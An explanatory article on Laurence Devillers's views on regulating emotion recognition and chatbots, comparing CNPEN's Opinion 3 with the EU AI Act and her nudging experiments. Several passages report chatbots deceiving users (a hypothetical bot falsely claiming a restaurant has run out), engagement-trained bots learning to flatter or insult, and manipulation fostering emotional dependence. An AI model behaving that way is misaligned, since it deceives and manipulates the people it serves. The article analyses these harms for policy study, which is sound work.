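# Laurence Devillers on regulating emotion recognition and chatbots

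## Who is Laurence Devillers, and what kind of regulation does she want?

Laurence Devillers (born 1962) is a French computer scientist who studies how machines detect emotion in speech and how people respond to machines that talk. She is professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University and a researcher at LISN, a digital-sciences laboratory of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. At LISN she heads HUMAAINE, a research chair on affective interaction between humans and machines. Since at least 2018 she has publicly argued for limits on the kind of system her field produces. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which the European Union adopted in 2024, covers both emotion recognition and chatbots, but Devillers thinks its requirements for chatbots are too weak.

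She came to the subject through speech recognition. According to Sorbonne University's *Laurence Devillers*, an undated profile from after 2019, her 1992 thesis combined neural networks with Markov models, a statistical technique for recognising speech sounds. She went on to build spoken dialogue systems, including some for the French railways, and began to model emotion in the voice in 2000. In 2016 she turned to what such systems do with the emotions they detect. She later did committee work, including serving on CNPEN, the national pilot committee for digital ethics, and working with AFNOR, the French standards body. She also writes for general readers. Polytechnique Insights' *Laurence Devillers* lists four books, from *Des robots et des hommes* (2017) to one on living with AI (2026).

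Devillers still supports developing robots with emotional functions, and has tried them out with elderly patients at the Broca hospital and in retirement homes. Ville de Paris' *Paris, l'IA et la participation citoyenne* (2024) transcribes a hearing at Paris city hall in which she called herself pro-technology and said she had worked for at least ten years on affective robots for old people, with her own parents in mind. She added that it would be unethical not to develop such tools.

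### Affective computing and the nudge

In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Laurence Devillers* (2018), the transcript of a hearing before French deputies, Devillers divides her field, affective computing, into three technologies. The first detects emotion in a person's behaviour, such as anger in the voice of someone calling a helpline. The second uses the detected emotion to change the machine's reply, so a voice assistant might give shorter answers to someone who sounds stressed. The third gives the machine an emotional manner of its own, so a smart speaker might tell you softly that it is sorry about your bad day.

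A product can have one of these without the others. Devillers gave the deputies the example of Gatebox, a Japanese device that shows a hologram of a young woman. It detects no emotion, but it calls its owner "darling" and sends him text messages while he is at work, and the owner supplies the feeling. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the face or the voice. This definition covers the angry caller's helpline, but not Gatebox as she described it or a program that declares its love in typed text. The law covers products like these two mainly as conversational agents, or chatbots, which are machines that talk with users in ordinary language, in speech or in writing.

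The owner of a Gatebox is engaging in anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits, such as feelings or responsibility, to a machine. It takes very little to trigger this habit. Devillers told the deputies that readers of her first book wrote to ask her what their robot vacuum cleaners were thinking when they stopped in the middle of the living room.

A nudge discreetly pushes someone towards one option while leaving the others open. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Devillers's example is a watch or phone that prompts its owner to go to bed in the evening. In 2018 she called nudging "gentle manipulation" and expected connected objects to amplify it, because an object that tracks a person's moods all day can learn when and how to push. She was then running Bad Nudge, a project at Paris-Saclay, with lawyers and behavioural economists.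 They were looking for ways to measure manipulation, such as how hard a machine presses someone to talk about subjects they would not have raised.

### The 2018 hearing

The hearing took place on 25 October 2018, before a National Assembly mission that was preparing the revision of France's bioethics law. It lasted fifty minutes, with three deputies present. Devillers complained that robotics had only a minor place in the planned text, even though robots affect people's health. The mission's president, Xavier Breton, then asked her whether giving robots legal personality was an interesting idea or a dangerous one.

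Devillers opposed giving robots legal personality. She argued that it is misleading to say a machine learns alone, because people write the algorithm, choose the data and set the rewards. Responsibility should therefore fall on the designers, and also on the users if the machine keeps learning while they use it, much as a dog's owner can train it to bite. Legal personality would also require setting money aside for each machine, which large groups could afford but start-ups could not. And if the law held the robot responsible, people might look no further, even though somebody has to change the code after an accident.

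The cost argument is the weakest, since a shared insurance fund might address it. The last argument is much harder to answer, because it concerns who has a reason to repair the system. From these arguments she concluded that regulation should be "flexible, intelligent" and based on observing how people use the machines.

Devillers wanted regulation to be flexible but not light. In the same session, she said that no framework existed for refusing devices that enter homes to treat or monitor patients, even though nobody had evaluated them. She also called the French bioethics committee's proposals on digital matters gravely insufficient. She proposed observatories where researchers from several disciplines would study real use and work out where limits were needed, but she left open how the law should impose those limits. She said she did not know how to stop companies from exploiting the emotions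 of lonely people.

### Opinion 3 and its authors

More detailed proposals appear in *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2021), the third opinion of the committee CNPEN. Devillers was co-rapporteur with Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at the French atomic energy commission (CEA). CNPEN was created in December 2019 in response to a request from the French Prime Minister. On 15 July that year, he had asked the president of the national bioethics committee to examine the ethics of digital technology, with three priorities: medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and conversational agents.

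The committee began in 2020 by interviewing people including a medical professor from Bordeaux, a sociologist and the staff of a recruitment software firm. From June to October of that year it ran a public consultation, a long questionnaire on topics from lying chatbots to chatbots that imitate the dead. About a hundred individuals and institutions replied. CNPEN spent three working sessions reading the answers but chose not to count them, so the consultation is a source of arguments and cases but not a measure of public opinion. On 15 September 2021 the members present at the plenary unanimously adopted the text, which contains thirteen recommendations, ten design principles and eleven research questions.

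In 2024 Devillers told the Paris councillors that she had steered the committee's work on conversational agents, and parts of the questionnaire and the opinion fit that claim. The questionnaire divides affective computing into the same three areas she had listed for the deputies. The opinion spreads responsibility among users, developers, trainers and manufacturers, which is close to what she had said about robots. But the working group had five other members besides the two rapporteurs, further contributors included one from the French data protection authority, and the committee lists 26 members. The overlap shows that she could vote for the text with conviction, but not who wrote a given sentence or what she gave up to get a unanimous vote.

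Press coverage of the opinion's release on 9 November 2021 shows some differences in emphasis. In Le Quotidien du Médecin, Grinbaum asks for a human guarantee in health care, while Devillers warns that biased systems may amplify discrimination and insists that users should always be able to understand and change some of the settings. Claude Kirchner, the committee's director, wants to "create a standard" modelled on Europe's data protection law. The opinion itself is CNPEN's, so only statements that a journalist attributes to Devillers by name count as her own position.

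### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission had published its proposal for the AI Act before CNPEN voted on its opinion, which cites the proposal in a footnote. The legislators sorted AI systems by risk. *Règlement IA* (2026), a diagram from the data protection authority CNIL, shows the risk levels as a pyramid.

The Act bans the practices at the top of the pyramid, such as social scoring and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement, which providers may sell only if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and testing. Chatbots are on the third level, where the law imposes transparency duties. Everything else is minimal risk. General-purpose models, the large models on which products like ChatGPT run, have separate obligations outside the pyramid.

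The levels can overlap. A chatbot that selects job applicants can also be a high-risk system, and no chatbot may use a banned practice.

The Act has taken effect in stages, and in 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved some of them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the adopted text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
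| 2 February 2025 | The bans begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions begin to apply, including transparency duties for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | An added ban begins, on AI for sexual deepfakes of real people and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment |
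| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

Under the original calendar in Article 113 of the Act, the two groups of high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 and August 2027. The law professor Ho-Dac (2024) describes this staged approach as progressive compliance in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*. The National Law Review reports the postponed dates in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

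A week before 2 August 2026, the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Accounts from that summer can be misleading about this. The introduction to JSS's *AI Act* (2026), an interview with a lawyer, lists provisions on high-risk systems among those that took effect on 2 August.

### Did her position harden?

Around the time of Opinion 3, Devillers was still reluctant to call for laws. "I'm not looking to regulate", she says in the Sorbonne University profile; she wanted to lay the foundations for good practice. Yet on the same page she asks for safeguards, so that the people who create these systems "don't go too far". The two remarks are consistent if engineers are responsible for good practice and legislatures for regulation. She takes a similar position in an early talk, *Machine affective et robot compagnon*, where she says that companion robots will have to obey moral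 rules and that people will have to implant those rules in the machine.

Devillers did not mention the AI Act at the Paris hearing of 20 September 2024, seven weeks after it entered into force. She asked for measurements and methods of evaluation, and she distrusted quality labels because a supplier can alter a system after it has earned one. She argued that these systems change with use, and so do their users. She had given Sorbonne students a set of problems, first on paper and then with ChatGPT, and some who had been right on paper switched to a wrong answer from ChatGPT. She gave no figures, so this is an anecdote, but it shows why a single check before sale would not satisfy her.

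She also asked the councillors whether they had read CNPEN's opinions. None had. (The ethics committee of the CNRS has paid more attention: it names her work among the recommendations on conversational agents that it endorses.)

Her most direct verdict on the Act came a year later, in DirectIndustry e-Magazine's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025). She now described three pillars for bringing order to a "lawless world": laws, including the AI Act; technical standards; and ethics, which she wants schools to teach from the earliest years. Of the Act she said "we were misled". It is not clear by whom, and she said next that "we decided" to class chatbots as a moderate risk. That is a common French label for the transparency level, which Nevejans (2024) also uses in conference slides on the Act. Yet Devillers said that children had killed themselves while using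 these systems and that emotional dependence had developed. The Act's only protection against this was a rule on subliminal manipulation, which she found too imprecise. She thought a new Californian law on companion chatbots was a better model because, as she described it, it requires companies to prevent emotional dependence.

She was a little unfair to the Act. Its bans also cover deliberately deceptive techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and both bans still apply to chatbots at the transparency level. But her main complaint holds, because the bans apply to conduct that is already seriously harmful or likely to become so, and she wanted a duty to prevent dependence before it reaches that point.

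Devillers's latest statement is the headline of a video interview that the parliamentary channel Public Sénat published on 4 December 2026, *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* ("Without guardrails, we are heading for major risks"; Jourdin, 2026). Jourdin introduces the interview with questions about machines that escape their creators or outgrow human intelligence. Those questions are the programme's, and they don't show that Devillers has changed her mind about superintelligence, which she called an absurdity in 2018 and marketing in 2025. (In the 2025 interview she also said that language models could not produce a plan of action, which the AI agents of 2026 have disproved, but her case for rules does not depend on that claim.) Her call for guardrails is not new, since she was already asking for safeguards in the Sorbonne profile.

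Her position on chatbots hardened. In 2018 she wanted rules to follow from observation and could not say what would stop the companies. By 2025 she was criticizing the AI Act, a binding law, as too weak and pointing to a stricter one. Part of that change is circumstance, since the Act did not exist in 2018. Her view of the danger barely changed. She had warned the deputies about machines that win people's attachment and then steer them, and she later accused the Act of underrating that danger. In both years she said she was in favour of the technology.

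## What limits did she want on machines that read emotions, and what did the EU adopt?

In 2018 Devillers told the deputies that affective computing, the field on which she had built her career, was not working at all well, but that start-ups were springing up in it anyway. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, her example was a patent Amazon had recently filed for a system that would detect the emotional state of sad, isolated people and use targeted marketing to offer them substitutes for human company. She found this unbearable. She said companies were exploiting such possibilities even though the technology was not robust and had not been evaluated.

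Devillers feared both inaccurate emotion detectors and accurate ones used to influence people, and the two problems call for different rules. A detector that often mistakes boredom for sadness needs testing, but one that reliably finds lonely people for a marketing department is a problem even if it passes every test, and it becomes more harmful as its accuracy improves. She expected to live among objects that would track her, pick up emotional cues too subtle for her to notice, and use them to influence her health decisions, purchases and politics.

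She defended emotional machines in medicine, arguing that robots could help people who had withdrawn into themselves because of degenerative disease. She had been speaking at intensive care congresses, and she thought doctors could learn a great deal from devices that observe patients as they come out of a coma or recover their memory after a stroke.

### A duty to try

Five years later, in *Ethical Considerations on Affective Computing*, Devillers and the psychologist Roddy Cowie (2023) argued that where affective computing can bring ethically significant benefits, it "has a duty to try". The benefits they have in mind are less stressful dealings with machines, the diagnosis and treatment of emotion-related disorders, tutoring software and relief from isolation.

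The duty to try obliges researchers to find out whether a benefit is real, but it does not amount to a licence to sell. Devillers and Cowie give several reasons to check. Recognition software works from a limited picture of what a person feels, and the picture is even more limited for certain groups. Users may develop warm feelings that have little basis in reality. Engaging systems can become addictive and manipulative, and whoever controls them gains a dangerous power. Devillers and Cowie leave the response to society as a whole, not only to their own field.

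CNPEN comes closer to setting a rule in Design Principle 8 of Opinion 3, from 2021, which asks chatbot developers to keep a system's use of affective computing in proportion to its purpose. A developer would have to ask whether the chatbot must detect emotion to do its job. A chatbot that sells train tickets probably does not need to know that a customer is sad, but one that follows patients with depression might.

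The principle is softly worded, since it says developers "should" respect proportionality and "carefully" consider emotion detection and artificial empathy. CNPEN's stated aim was only to stop users from projecting emotions onto the chatbot and crediting it with an inner self. The text belongs to the whole committee, but it fits what Devillers had told the deputies, since a tool would be allowed in a hospital while the same tool would be questionable in a marketing department. The hearing and the opinion both predate the EU's workplace and school ban, so neither contains a judgment on it.

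### How the ban got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include that ban. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a 2025 legal analysis, describes how it was added. The Commission classed emotion recognition as high-risk only when police forces or migration, asylum and border authorities used it. European data protection authorities called for a general ban in June 2021, and civil society groups did the same that November. In June 2023 the European Parliament included a workplace ban in its amendments.

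By then employers could buy products marketed as revealing employees' mental states from their faces, voices, posture or brain activity. Wolters Kluwer names HireVue, Emotiv and Cogito among the companies that sell them. Some of the products use sensors built into earbuds or into headbands inside hard hats.

Article 5(1)(f) of the final Act forbids companies to sell or use AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the ban by citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because the expression of emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education.

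The imbalance of power explains the limits of the ban. If legislators had acted only on the scientific doubts, they would have had no reason to leave out shops, since emotion detectors are no more reliable on customers.

Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III. Article 50(3) also requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to tell people that they are exposed to it.

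The ban and the duty to inform already apply. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The high-risk duties will begin only in December 2027 because the Digital Omnibus postponed them for biometrics and some other areas, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

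Until then, a company can analyse its customers' emotions if it tells them so. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet oblige anyone to test whether the analysis works, so they do not yet address Devillers's 2018 complaint that nobody evaluates these systems.

The notice can be short. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty covers children as well as adults, and recordings that a company analyses afterwards as well as live use. The deployer must give the information by the first exposure at the latest. A message before a computer game starts, telling players that it records their faces and captures their emotions, would be enough. Police can be exempt. The Act does not require the notice to give the reason for the analysis, although data protection law may. Article 50(3) therefore requires the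 deployer to tell people that a machine is analysing their emotions, but not to answer CNPEN's question of whether it needs to.

### What counts as reading an emotion

The Act's rules on emotion recognition depend on biometric data, which it defines broadly. Unlike the EU's general data protection law, the Act does not require that the data identify anyone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count gait, heartbeat, brain signals and typing rhythm as biometric data, along with the face and voice. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that a Commission draft from May 2026 lists smartwatch software as high-risk if it detects feelings while tracking data such as heart rate. CNPEN had already asked public authorities to supervise chatbots that use such physiological data, because it was concerned about dependence.

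The legal definition of emotion recognition excludes systems that detect physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it does not cover a system that warns a tired lorry driver. It also excludes software that only detects an obvious expression or gesture, such as a smile, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion, such as happiness.

The exclusion of written text from the ban is uncertain. Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI systems that "infer emotions" and does not mention biometric data. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the article as covering only systems that use biometric data, for consistency with the rest of the Act. That interpretation is sensible, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

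### A call centre under the rules

In a call centre, for example, how the EU rules apply depends on whose emotions a machine reads and what it reads them from. The table shows how the two sets of Commission guidelines apply to five uses.

| Use | Does the workplace ban apply? | High-risk duties from December 2027? | Duty to inform now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tracks anger in employees' voices | Yes | Banned anyway | Banned anyway |
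| The same software, only for an employee's own training | No, if the results cannot affect the job | Yes | Yes |
| Software tracks anger in customers' voices | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot infers a customer's mood from typed words | No | No, not on this ground | No, not on this ground |
| A chatbot infers a customer's mood from typing rhythm | No | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the European Commission's example of a prohibited practice, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats it in *Prohibited practices*. The ban also protects job applicants, trainees and contractors. An employer could not avoid the ban by presenting the software as a health measure, because the Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means certified medical devices, and a system to detect burnout or depression among staff remains illegal. Measuring stress is acceptable only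 where stress creates a specific danger, such as near dangerous machines or chemicals, which a call centre does not have.

The training row is odd because the Act makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, yet the Commission also allows emotion recognition for personal training, provided that the human resources department never sees the results and they don't affect the working relationship. A court might agree that such training is harmless, or it might hold that the Commission has invented an exception.

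The Commission has little objection to using the software on customers, and suggests that it could help employees cope with angry callers. But calls also include the employee's voice. In comparable cases, such as cameras that look for aggression in a football crowd and also film the security staff, the Commission accepts that capturing employees is sometimes unavoidable. It asks deployers for safeguards and holds them responsible for any harm to those employees. A harder case would be a monthly average of customers' anger for each employee, which would also measure the employee even though no software had analysed the employee's voice.

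The notice requirement does not cover text typed to a chatbot, because words on a screen are not biometric data. A customer who tells a helpline "I've had enough" must be notified if software analyses their tone, but a customer who types the same words to a chatbot need not be, unless the software also analyses how they type. Under a separate rule, the chatbot must still make clear that it is a machine.

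By the same reasoning, the workplace ban would not cover a system like the one in Amazon's patent if it worked from the voice, since the Commission expressly excludes emotion recognition that uses voice assistants to target advertising. The system would be high-risk, and its owner would have to be told about it. The Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people might still apply to it, subject to their threshold of serious harm. The EU thus banned emotion recognition by employers but regulated its use in selling, which Devillers had complained about.

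Her medical projects are less restricted. The Commission places care robots outside the ban, along with doctors' use of emotion recognition during an examination. An employer or school that relies on the medical or safety exception must show that the use is strictly necessary and proportionate, and check whether something less intrusive would work. This test is close to the one in Design Principle 8, but it is enforceable by a fine and applies only to uses under the exceptions.

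### Should the ban have been total?

Some critics want emotion recognition to be illegal in every context, whatever its purpose. EPIC (2024), a privacy research centre in Washington, argued this to the Dutch data protection authority. Its scientific case rests on a 2019 review of more than a thousand studies of facial expression. The reviewers found that people do not reliably make the same face for the same emotion, that no set of facial movements belongs to one emotion alone, and that context and culture change what an expression means. Recital 44 lists the same weaknesses.

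EPIC concludes that the task is probably impossible. Devillers said in 2018 that the technology was not working "at the moment", which implies that it might work later. The evidence in the review does not quite settle the question, because it is about faces and she works mainly on voices. EPIC says that the evidence for voice analysis is no better, and cites an aggression detector for schools that ProPublica examined in 2019. Cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off, but its developers had trained it in a Dutch pub district. Its failure is a good argument for testing systems where people will use them, as Devillers asks, but a weaker argument that no such system can work.

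EPIC's better argument is that people who know a machine is judging their feelings begin to perform for it. Workers make an extra effort to look cheerful, and pupils keep quiet. In a survey that EPIC cites, 58% of students said monitoring had made them hold back their honest thoughts. The survey covered school monitoring in general, so the figure is only indirect evidence about emotion recognition. Still, a proportionality test has to count this harm even when the software is accurate.

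The two positions conflict over the medical and safety exceptions. EPIC opposes both exceptions and argues that limits on driving hours and sensors that detect swerving can deal with drowsy drivers. This example doesn't support its case, because the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion, so even a total ban on emotion recognition would still allow fatigue detectors in vehicles. EPIC has a stronger argument that the software fails most often with disabled and neurodivergent people. Devillers and Cowie concede much the same about "certain groups".

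Yet the exception may also help these people. The European Commission would allow a device that assists an autistic employee, for instance by helping them understand what a colleague feels. Researchers can measure how often a particular device misleads the people it is for, but a total ban would rule it out whatever they found. Proportionality therefore seems the better approach for care, as long as someone does the measuring. EPIC has the stronger case on advertising, which offers so little benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

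Researchers in affective computing can object that even the existing ban covers useful work. Devillers and Cowie list tutoring software among the benefits, and software that detects a pupil's frustration could slow down or try another explanation. Under the Commission's interpretation, a language app that recognises emotions is legal when someone uses it privately but illegal when a school requires it. The exception for learning through role-play, such as training actors, is too narrow to help.

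EPIC reports that in 2017 a business school in Paris used eye-tracking and facial analysis on students taking online classes, and the software alerted both the student and the professor when the student's attention seemed to lapse. The ban is severe because students cannot easily refuse such a system, and it reports on them to the person who marks their work. A tutoring program that adapted to a student's frustration without reporting it to anyone would be much less threatening, but the ban does not generally distinguish between the two. The Act does not cover research and development, so researchers can study such a program even if schools cannot use it.

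### Gaps in the ban

The opposite complaint, that the ban covers too little, appeared within weeks of the ban taking effect. Prégent (2025) raised it in *Is there not an obvious loophole in the AI act's ban*. Wolters Kluwer and EPIC both worry that, under the rule on obvious expressions, a company could claim that its product only registers smiles while selling it as a guide to what employees feel. EPIC names Retorio, which makes coaching software for customer service staff. Retorio says the AI Act does not apply because its software is only "checking facial expressions", yet the software suggests to employees how other people might label the emotion on their faces.

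The Commission's guidelines, published after EPIC wrote, close part of this gap. A provider cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude", and software that infers from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy qualifies as emotion recognition. But the Commission also accepts that a broadcaster may use software to count how often its presenters smile at the camera. A manager who receives that count can still infer that a presenter is unhappy, although the software may not make that inference.

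Another weakness of the Act is that it does not say whether stress is an emotion or, like fatigue, a physical state. The Commission refused to allow general stress monitoring at work, and Wolters Kluwer infers from this that stress counts as an emotion. That seems right, though manufacturers of stress-monitoring wristbands have a commercial interest in arguing otherwise.

The largest gap is for typed text, and it matters most for the products Devillers now worries about. As the Commission reads the ban, it does not cover an employer who uses software to infer mood from the wording of staff messages, or a companion chatbot that adjusts its replies to a user's sadness. CNPEN's Design Principle 8 covers the chatbot, because it applies to spoken and written conversation and is not limited to biometric data, but it is not legally binding.

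## What did she want chatbots to disclose, and how far may they influence people?

In 2018 Devillers told the deputies that companies could, for example, design talking machines to introduce themselves as machines, instead of as "Sofia, Nadine or Alexa", and to disconnect after a set time. In the Assemblée nationale transcript she presents both as design choices and does not ask for a law requiring either. She also complained that most of these machines had women's first names and portrayed women deplorably, and said that 80% of their designers were men.

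Telling users that a chatbot is a machine corrects the false belief that it is human. A time limit can also help people who know their companion is a machine but still can't stop talking to it. The AI Act contains a version of the disclosure rule but no time limit.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Opinion 3, the collective text of 2021 for which Devillers was co-rapporteur, states in Recommendation 2 that anyone who communicates with a chatbot must be told clearly and intelligibly that it is a machine. CNPEN left the format and timing to be decided case by case. French law did not require this disclosure at the time. California had required it since July 2019, but only for chatbots that sell products or try to persuade voters.

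Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers any AI system intended to interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. Unlike Recommendation 2, which has no exceptions, the article exempts cases where this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. It also exempts some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

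The exception for obvious cases makes sense for a program on a website that sells chatbots, but less so when the user is a five-year-old or a patient with dementia, who may not notice what an observant adult would. Under Recital 132 of the Act, providers should therefore take age and disability into account when they intend a system for such users.

Under Recommendation 1, a chatbot's manufacturer also "must limit its personification" and warn users about the biases that anthropomorphism produces. CNPEN feared that people would come to hold the chatbot responsible for what it said. But it did not want to remove every human trait, because a "virtual nurse" may get patients to follow their treatment partly by seeming like a person. It wanted the limits to depend on the use. A chatbot that gives the public legal information, for example, should sound different enough that nobody mistakes it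 for a human.

The committee was more lenient about names than Devillers had been about Alexa. It thought it unrealistic to forbid users from naming their machines, and that banning chatbots from ever using "I" would cause as many problems as it solved. It asked for fair default names, pronouns and voices in public services, and for settings that owners of personal chatbots can change.

The AI Act has no general limit on personification. A company may give its companion chatbot a woman's name, a warm voice and an invented childhood, as long as users learn that it is AI and the company does not violate the bans on manipulation.

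Design Principle 10 has no direct counterpart either. Under this principle, developers should explain what emotional chatbots can and cannot do, so that users do not overestimate the simulation. A notice that says "You are talking to an AI" does not explain that any sympathy the chatbot expresses is the result of a calculation. The emotion recognition notice in Article 50(3) applies to machines that read feelings and does not cover those that only imitate them.

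### Marking what machines write

A notice at the start of a conversation no longer helps once someone copies the chatbot's answer into an essay or onto a news site. In its 2023 opinion on generative AI, another collective text, the committee called for watermarks to distinguish machine-made text from human writing.

Article 50(2) comes close to this request by requiring providers to mark synthetic text, sound, images and video in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Drafts of the EU's voluntary code of practice combined several techniques, including metadata and invisible watermarks, because none is reliable enough alone.

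However, people reading machine-written text will not notice a mark meant for software unless a detector checks for it. Article 50(4) requires a visible disclosure only when the text informs the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for.

### Influence with consent

Under Recommendation 5, manufacturers that design chatbots to influence behaviour must tell users that this function exists, obtain their consent and let them withdraw it at any time. CNPEN wanted to know whether a nudge serves the goal of the developer, the user or the community, and did not condemn all nudging.

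The committee's example is a chatbot that refuses to order a fast-food meal because the user has not exercised enough. The chatbot could falsely say that the restaurant has run out, or give a long medical explanation. The committee left this dilemma open. But it held that undisclosed deception infringes people's autonomy, and called for strict limits on manipulation, however useful the result.

The lie about the restaurant would probably be legal under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. The article bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The lie is deceptive and changes what the customer eats, but missing out on a burger does not significantly harm them.

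The legislators widened this ban. The 2021 proposal, as CNPEN summarised it, covered subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. The final version adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it applies even when distorting behaviour is an effect of the system rather than its objective. But it has no consent procedure. If a chatbot mildly steers people towards its owner's products, the AI Act does not require the owner to disclose this or ask their permission, although consumer law may forbid misleading them.

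Under Recommendation 6, manufacturers should try to make malicious manipulation and threats technically impossible. Users should also be able to flag unwanted expressions so that the developer changes the chatbot.

A chatbot can become manipulative even if its designers mean no harm. Developers often measure a chatbot's success by engagement, or how willing people are to keep talking to it. A system trained by reinforcement learning tries different replies and keeps those that earn the highest reward, and the reward may be a longer conversation. CNPEN warned that if users tend to answer insults, a chatbot could learn to insult them. A chatbot can learn to flatter users in the same way, and the flagging system would catch little of this because few people report compliments.

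### The Bad Nudge experiments

Devillers had told the deputies that her Bad Nudge project was looking for ways to measure manipulation. RITM, an economics laboratory at Paris-Saclay, describes the project as a collaboration between its digital economists and her speech team at LIMSI, the CNRS laboratory where she then worked. The partners considered devices such as Google Home obscure, unregulated and unevaluated. The research continued under her HUMAAINE chair, which won a €595,084 grant from the French National Research Agency. According to RITM, the team aims to develop tools for evaluating nudges by testing them on more and less vulnerable groups of people.

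*Nudges with conversational agents and social robots* (Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya, Vasilescu and Devillers, 2020) describes the project's first experiment, with 91 French-speaking children aged 5 to 10 at a private primary school. The researchers compared conversations with an adapted Google Home speaker, the humanoid robot Pepper and a human. In the first results, the speaker and the robot influenced the children more than the human did.

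The researchers also labelled the children's emotions, interest and understanding, and tested software that detects such states from the voice. They wanted to build an automatic nudging system that adapts to its user. Such a system would be similar to the machine Devillers had warned the deputies about, although her team wanted it for research.

The result is striking but, as the team says, preliminary, and pupils at one private school cannot represent children in general. Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers (2024) got a different outcome in a later experiment, reported in *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans*. They recruited 98 people, more than half of them over 45, through an association that organises cultural events in Paris.

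The participants first rated in writing, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to adopt seven ecological habits, such as buying an electric car or French green beans. Each then talked to a Pepper robot, a Google Home speaker or one of three women from the research team. All of them followed the same script, and people behind the scenes operated the robot and the speaker. The partner argued for or against each habit and asked for a new rating. In one nudge against French beans, the partner warned that pesticides could cause breathing problems and cognitive dysfunction.

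People who talked to a human changed their ratings significantly on four of the seven habits, compared with two for the robot and two for the speaker. Kalashnikova and colleagues conclude that the human influenced answers to more questions, whereas the team had found the reverse with children.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers did not test directly whether the human had a larger effect than the machines. They ran 21 separate tests, one for each habit and kind of partner, and counted the significant results. One of the speaker's two significant results is exactly at the threshold. For green beans, the evidence for a change was stronger with the robot (p = 0.0001) than with the human (p = 0.005). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the nudge had no effect.

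Kalashnikova and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were unbalanced and that they need another round of recordings. They also suspect that participants gave high ratings in the written survey to look like good citizens. If so, some of the change may have come from the relaxed conversation rather than the nudge.

The experiments support the claim that a machine reading from a script can change some people's answers, but not that machines generally persuade better than humans. They also don't test Recommendation 5, because nobody compared people who knew about the nudge with people who did not. In the adult study, the researchers even added quiz questions to distract participants from the real purpose.

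The adults could see that they were talking to a robot or a loudspeaker, and some changed their answers anyway. Article 50(1) would probably not require a notice in such a case, since it is obvious that the speaker is a machine. But the participants did not know that the machine was trying to influence them. Calboli (2022), in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, cites the children's experiment as a sign that robots that nudge already exist, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the ethics of programming them.

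### Toys, patients and the dead

The opinion is stricter about children than about adults. In Recommendation 7, CNPEN says public authorities must assess how chatbots in toys influence children's behaviour and regulate them with regard to linguistic, emotional and cultural development. CNPEN reasoned that children already talk to stuffed animals and become more attached to a toy that answers.

EU law has a partial counterpart outside the AI Act in the new toy safety regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, which requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health when they assess the safety of digital toys. The regulation will apply only from August 2030, almost nine years after the opinion. Under it, manufacturers make the first assessment, whereas the committee wanted public authorities to do it. A 2026 report for the French government, by a commission under the AI and digital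 council CIANum, has a section on AI toys as a new area of vulnerability.

Under Recommendation 8, manufacturers should respect the dignity and autonomy of vulnerable people. Medical chatbots in particular must not encourage excessive trust, and patients must not be able to confuse them with a qualified doctor. CNPEN observed that some patients trust a chatbot more easily than a psychiatrist because it does not seem to judge them. This trust can help them talk about their illness, but it also gives whoever controls the chatbot more influence over them.

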